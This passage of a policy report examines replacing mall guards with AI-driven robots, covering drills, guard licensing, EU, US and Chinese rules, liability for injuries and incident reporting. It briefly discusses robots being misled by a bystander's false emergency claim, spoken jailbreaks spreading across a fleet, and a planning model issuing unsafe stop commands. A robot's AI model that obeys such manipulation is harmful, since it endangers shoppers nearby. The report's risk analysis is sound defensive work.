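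A single guard would probably fail the second part. If the five exits are 100 metres apart and moving each robot takes a minute, the guard needs about five minutes to push the robots and almost five more to walk between the exits. The company would need to either keep more people on site or show in repeated tests that the location boundary prevents the robots from stopping at exits, even when the planning model generates a command to stop there.

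The company should repeat both parts with the robots' connection cut, so that the guard must use the stop button on each machine, and with the most experienced operator off duty. In a final variation, an actor phones the control room, claims to be the duty manager and asks the operator to restart the robots. The operator passes by calling the manager back on a listed number and leaving the robots off until the technician has inspected them.

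## Checking permission, liability and reporting duties

The company can later drop the limits, drills and staffing levels described so far, so an assessor also needs to know which of them a regulator, court or insurer could enforce. As of December 2026, laws cover parts of a plan to replace guards with robots, including the robot's design, its software, face recognition and compensation for injuries. But neither California nor the United Kingdom, the two places compared below, appears to require a regulator to approve the plan as a whole.

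### Licences for guards but not for robots

California requires anyone who guards premises for a security company to be at least 18, pass state and federal criminal record checks and complete 40 hours of training. Guards must complete eight of those hours, on arrest powers and the use of force, before their first shift and the rest within six months. In the United Kingdom, guards who work for a security contractor need a licence from the Security Industry Authority (SIA), the national regulator. Applicants take a security course and a first-aid course, and the SIA checks their identity and criminal record. Guards who work directly for a mall generally don't need an SIA licence, while California registers them separately and requires less training.

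Neither system has a test for robots. California's law defines a security company by the people it supplies, so it is unclear whether a firm that leases out only robots needs a licence. A mall could therefore replace a trained guard with a machine that no regulator has examined for guard work.

In Britain, people who watch the public through cameras for a contractor usually need a surveillance licence from the Security Industry Authority (SIA). That probably includes someone in Leeds who watches through a robot's cameras, but the SIA would struggle to enforce the requirement against someone in Manila. California has no licence written for remote robot operators. The company can close both gaps by contractually requiring its remote operators to have a guard's training and background check wherever they work.

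Replacing guards may also remove a reporting duty. A California security company must tell the state regulator within seven business days if a guard has a physical altercation that leaves a member of the public needing medical attention. A robot is not a registered guard, so the company might not have to report a similar injury caused by a robot.

The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 will also require British venues where 800 or more people may be present at once to take reasonably practicable steps against attacks, such as monitoring the premises, and to document those steps for the SIA. The government does not plan to bring the Act into force before April 2027. The Act does not require guards or forbid robots, but a mall with fewer staff would have to explain how it could still lead people to safety.

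### What the European Union requires

EU law mostly regulates the companies that make and sell the robot. The duties it imposes take effect on different dates, and in 2026 the EU postponed some of them.

| Date | Law | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act | Bans on certain uses, including most live face recognition by police in public places |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act | Duty to let people know that they are dealing with an AI system |
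| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Makers report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive | New liability rules for products that go on the market after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | New safety rules for machines, including autonomous mobile ones |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | High-risk duties for face recognition, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
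| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | The remaining security requirements for new products |
| 2 August 2028 | Machinery Regulation | Requirements for high-risk AI in machines, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The Machinery Regulation matters most for injuries. A correction moved its starting date from 14 to 20 January 2027, as IBF Solutions notes, though some guides still give the earlier date. The farm-machinery industry summary *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from CEMA, describes two rules for autonomous machines that resemble the safeguards proposed for the example mall. The machine must send alerts to its supervisor, who can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. It must also travel safely within a defined working area, using physical borders or obstacle detection. According to this summary, a maker could rely on obstacle detection alone, which would not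 keep a robot out of a forbidden corridor.

An outside body must assess some machines before they go on sale. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of such machines, including safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A trained network that detects people and triggers the brakes might fall into that category, though lawyers could dispute whether its behaviour still evolves after training ends. If an ordinary laser scanner triggers the brakes, the maker can generally assess the robot without an outside body, even if the model that plans its route is unpredictable. The more dependable design may therefore get less outside scrutiny, so the company should pay for an independent test.

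The AI Act originally applied its full high-risk rules to AI with a safety function in a machine. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), exempts machinery from most of these rules and requires the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the AI Act articles concerned, including those on quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes. A maker that sells a robot in 2027 must meet the general safety rules for machines, but probably not yet the AI-specific ones.

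It is also uncertain whether those later requirements will cover the model that plans the robot's actions. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one that is meant to prevent risks or whose failure endangers people. A planner that can send a robot into a shopper seems to meet the second condition. But under the regulation's introductory text, systems that only provide automation or user assistance do not serve a safety function, and a maker could argue that the planner is such a system.

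The AI Act still covers face recognition. Its ban on live recognition applies to law enforcement, so it would not normally stop a private mall from running its own watchlist. The high-risk duties for such systems start in December 2027, but they will not cover every robot. A maker that has lawfully sold one unit before that date can keep selling the same design under the old rules until it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in some stations and airports, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

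Data protection law already limits such watchlists. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million over a face recognition system meant to detect people whom courts had banned from its shops.

Makers also lack most of the technical standards that would show them how to comply with the AI Act. By October 2026, only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

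The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets deadlines for makers who learn that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the final report is due within a month. These duties also cover products sold before the Act applies in full, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

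The maker does not have to give early warning of flaws that researchers have found but no criminal has used, so the mall's contract should require it to disclose those too. It is unclear whether a spoken jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the Act. If it does not, a phrase that jailbreaks every robot in the fleet could circulate and no one would have a duty to report it.

### The US restriction on foreign-made robots

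The United States restricts robots according to where they are made. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made mobile robots to its Covered List of products it treats as a national security risk. The FCC's stated reasons are that dependence on foreign suppliers could disrupt the economy and national security, and that attackers could use networked robots to spy on Americans or take control of the machines (FCC, 2026). A body convened by the White House made this assessment, but the FCC did not disclose which agencies took part, according to Nextgov's *FCC blocks approval of new foreign-made robots, power inverters*.

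The listing blocks the FCC authorization that a new model needs before anyone can import or sell it. Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* reproduces the definition, which covers humanoids, robot dogs and wheeled robots above 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) that have a sensor, a network connection and navigation software. That covers almost any robot guard. Robots from allied countries count as foreign too. A robot counts as domestic only if it is made in a US factory and American components make up more than 65 per cent of its component costs, or 75 per cent from 2029, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*.

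Models the FCC had already authorized can stay on sale, and their owners can keep using them. The listing does not restrict federal agencies. Makers of new models can apply to the Department of War for an exemption until 1 January 2028. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) shows that seven robot companies had received exemptions by late October, for products including lawn mowers, a floor cleaner and warehouse vehicles.

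The Covered List is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular robot is safe. A foreign humanoid with known security flaws can stay on sale if the FCC authorized it before the listing, while its better-protected successor needs an exemption. An American robot can avoid the restriction even if no one has tested how well it resists hacking.

A mall that buys an older foreign model also faces a maintenance problem. An FCC waiver allows software updates that reduce harm to consumers until at least 1 January 2029, but Sidley notes that it does not cover hardware changes. If the mall bought such robots in early 2027 and used them for five years, the waiver might expire with three years of use left. The mall should ask the maker how it would deliver security fixes after the waiver expires.

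### Registered robots in China

China has begun registering humanoid robots and giving each a digital identity. This identity can help investigators trace a robot to its maker and owner after an accident, but it is not evidence that the robot can work safely in a crowd. China does not appear to have a national permit for robot guards in private malls. The police robots in Hangzhou and Shenzhen are a weak precedent for these guards because a mall company has no police powers.

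Its rules on face recognition are more specific. Since June 2025, organisations may install face recognition equipment in public places only where public security requires it, and they must put up clear signs. An organisation that stores the face data of 100,000 people must file details with the authorities. If the example mall's robots stored the faces of all 30,000 daily visitors, and nobody visited twice, the mall would reach that number on the fourth day.

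### Who pays if a false instruction injures a shopper

Suppose a security contractor runs the robots in the example mall. A teenager falsely tells one of them that someone has collapsed behind it. The robot turns abruptly and knocks down a 70-year-old shopper, who breaks her hip. No court appears to have decided a case like this, so the table shows likely arguments rather than settled law.

| Possible defendant | Main claim | Likely defence | Untested point |
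|---|---|---|---|
| Mall company | It did not take reasonable care of its visitors | It chose a competent contractor and tested the robot | Whether it is reasonable to replace guards with robots that strangers can mislead |
| Security contractor | It instructed, tested or supervised the robot carelessly | Its staff followed the procedure and had no time to react | Whether it is responsible for a robot as it would be for an employee |
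| Robot maker | The robot was defective | The contractor altered the robot or ignored the instructions for use | Whether believing a false statement is a defect |
| Model developer | Its model was a defective component | It never approved the model for steering robots near people | Whether a general model can be defective for a task that another company chose |
| Bystander | He caused the injury deliberately or carelessly | He meant it as a joke and could not foresee the injury | How much of the blame a court would shift from the companies to him |

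The shopper's most obvious claim is against the mall company, which invited her in. Its defence depends partly on whether it could have foreseen the trick. If its acceptance test showed that false emergencies could fool the robot, she can use the results to prove that the company knew this. A court could also treat a failure to test as carelessness, so skipping the test may not protect the company.

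Using a robot changes what the shopper must prove in a claim against the contractor. An employer normally has to pay for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A robot cannot be negligent in law, so the shopper would have to prove either that a person, such as the remote operator or the manager who approved the system prompt, was careless, or that the product was defective.

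The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes a product claim easier. It treats software, including AI models, as a product and holds makers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. The shopper must still prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. Member states had to write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026, so the assessor should check the law in the mall's country.

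The teenager's part in the accident does not reduce what the maker owes her under the directive. If her losses are €100,000 and a court attributes 60 per cent of the blame to him and 40 per cent to a defect, the maker owes her the full €100,000. It can then try to recover €60,000 from the teenager, who probably cannot pay.

In California, a similar division of blame could leave her with less. Suppose she sues the mall company for carelessness, claiming $70,000 in medical costs and $30,000 for pain. If the court finds the company 40 per cent to blame, it owes all the medical costs but only 40 per cent of the amount for pain, a total of $82,000. If nobody can identify the teenager, she goes without the other $18,000.

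The maker might argue that the contractor had changed the robot. Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control can become liable as a manufacturer. A system prompt that tells the robot to approach suspected thieves might count as a substantial modification. The model developer's terms of use may forbid such work, which could help the developer recover money from the maker. But under the directive, no contract can exclude liability to an injured person.

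The directive does not cover claims that the mall or the contractor was careless. The Commission proposed a separate law to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025, so these claims fall under each country's ordinary negligence rules.

### Making a delimited setting binding

A mall's robots do not need a permit like the one that restricted Cruise's cars to certain streets and hours, but other laws can enforce some of the limits. In England, for example, the rule against stopping at fire exits is already binding because fire safety law requires whoever controls a building to keep its escape routes clear. The fire authority can also restrict the use of a dangerous building.

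The maker can also limit the robot's intended use. If the instructions allow the robot only in buildings closed to the public and the company uses it among shoppers, the company loses much of its defence after an accident. The limit does not help if the maker, hoping to sell more robots, defines the intended use as broadly as "commercial premises".

A contract can cover every limit proposed for the example mall, from hours to network access. The mall should have the right to inspect the robots' logs and to stop the robots immediately after a breach. However, the two companies can amend their contract whenever they both want to. To prevent that, they could require written consent from the insurer or an outside assessor before loosening any limit.

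Insurance is probably the strongest of these tools because the company needs cover every day. A policy could apply only while the robots stay within the agreed setting. But under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer generally cannot refuse a claim over a breach that could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. If a robot allowed to run until 6 a.m. hits a shopper at 9 a.m., the breach clearly could have increased that risk. If it hits a cleaner at midnight while carrying an unapproved lamp, the insurer may still have to pay.

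If the insurer refuses to pay, the injured person could bear the loss instead of the company, which might have too little money to compensate them. A better policy term would require the insurer to compensate the victim first and then recover the money from the company. The assessor should also check that the policy covers a whole fleet failing at once, since insurers often cap the total they pay for one event.

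### What incident reports have to record

Each existing reporting duty would cover only some robot injuries. British employers must report an accident at work that sends a member of the public to hospital for treatment. US federal workplace rules require employers to report deaths and hospital admissions of employees, but not of members of the public. The Cyber Resilience Act concerns hacked products, so it would not cover a robot that rolls over someone's foot because of an ordinary fault. None of these rules requires operators to report how many hours their robots worked.

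The example company should collect the missing information from the first day, and its insurer or a regulator could ask other operators to use the same form.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Robot-hours and close encounters with people every month, even if nothing happened | Turns a count of injuries into a rate |
| Place, time and number of people nearby | Separates a closed building from a crowded concourse |
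| Injury, treatment and the person's age group, with a check a week later | Catches a fracture that seemed to be a bruise |
| Contact without injury, emergency stops and blocked exits | Reveals problems before someone is badly hurt |
| Robot model, software and prompt version, and who was in control | Links accidents that share a cause |
| What bystanders said or showed to the robot | Distinguishes manipulation from malfunction |
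| A single incident number and the robot's identity | Prevents double counting |

Recordings of what bystanders said are personal data, so the company should keep them only for incidents and restrict who can listen to them.

Suppose ten operators together report one million robot-hours and four injuries that needed treatment. The best estimate is four injuries per million hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 10. If the operators reported only half of the injuries, the best estimate would be eight per million hours.

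The setting can change the injury rate even more. If three of the four injuries happened during 100,000 hours in crowded concourses, the rate there was 30 per million hours. The rate in closed buildings, with one injury in the other 900,000 hours, was about 1.1 per million. A mall that relied on the combined rate of four per million would underestimate the risk in its concourse by a factor of 7.5.

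Operators should fill in the same form for human guards. They should also send it to someone outside the company, because a manager who has promised savings from robots has a reason to record a shopper's fall as clumsiness.
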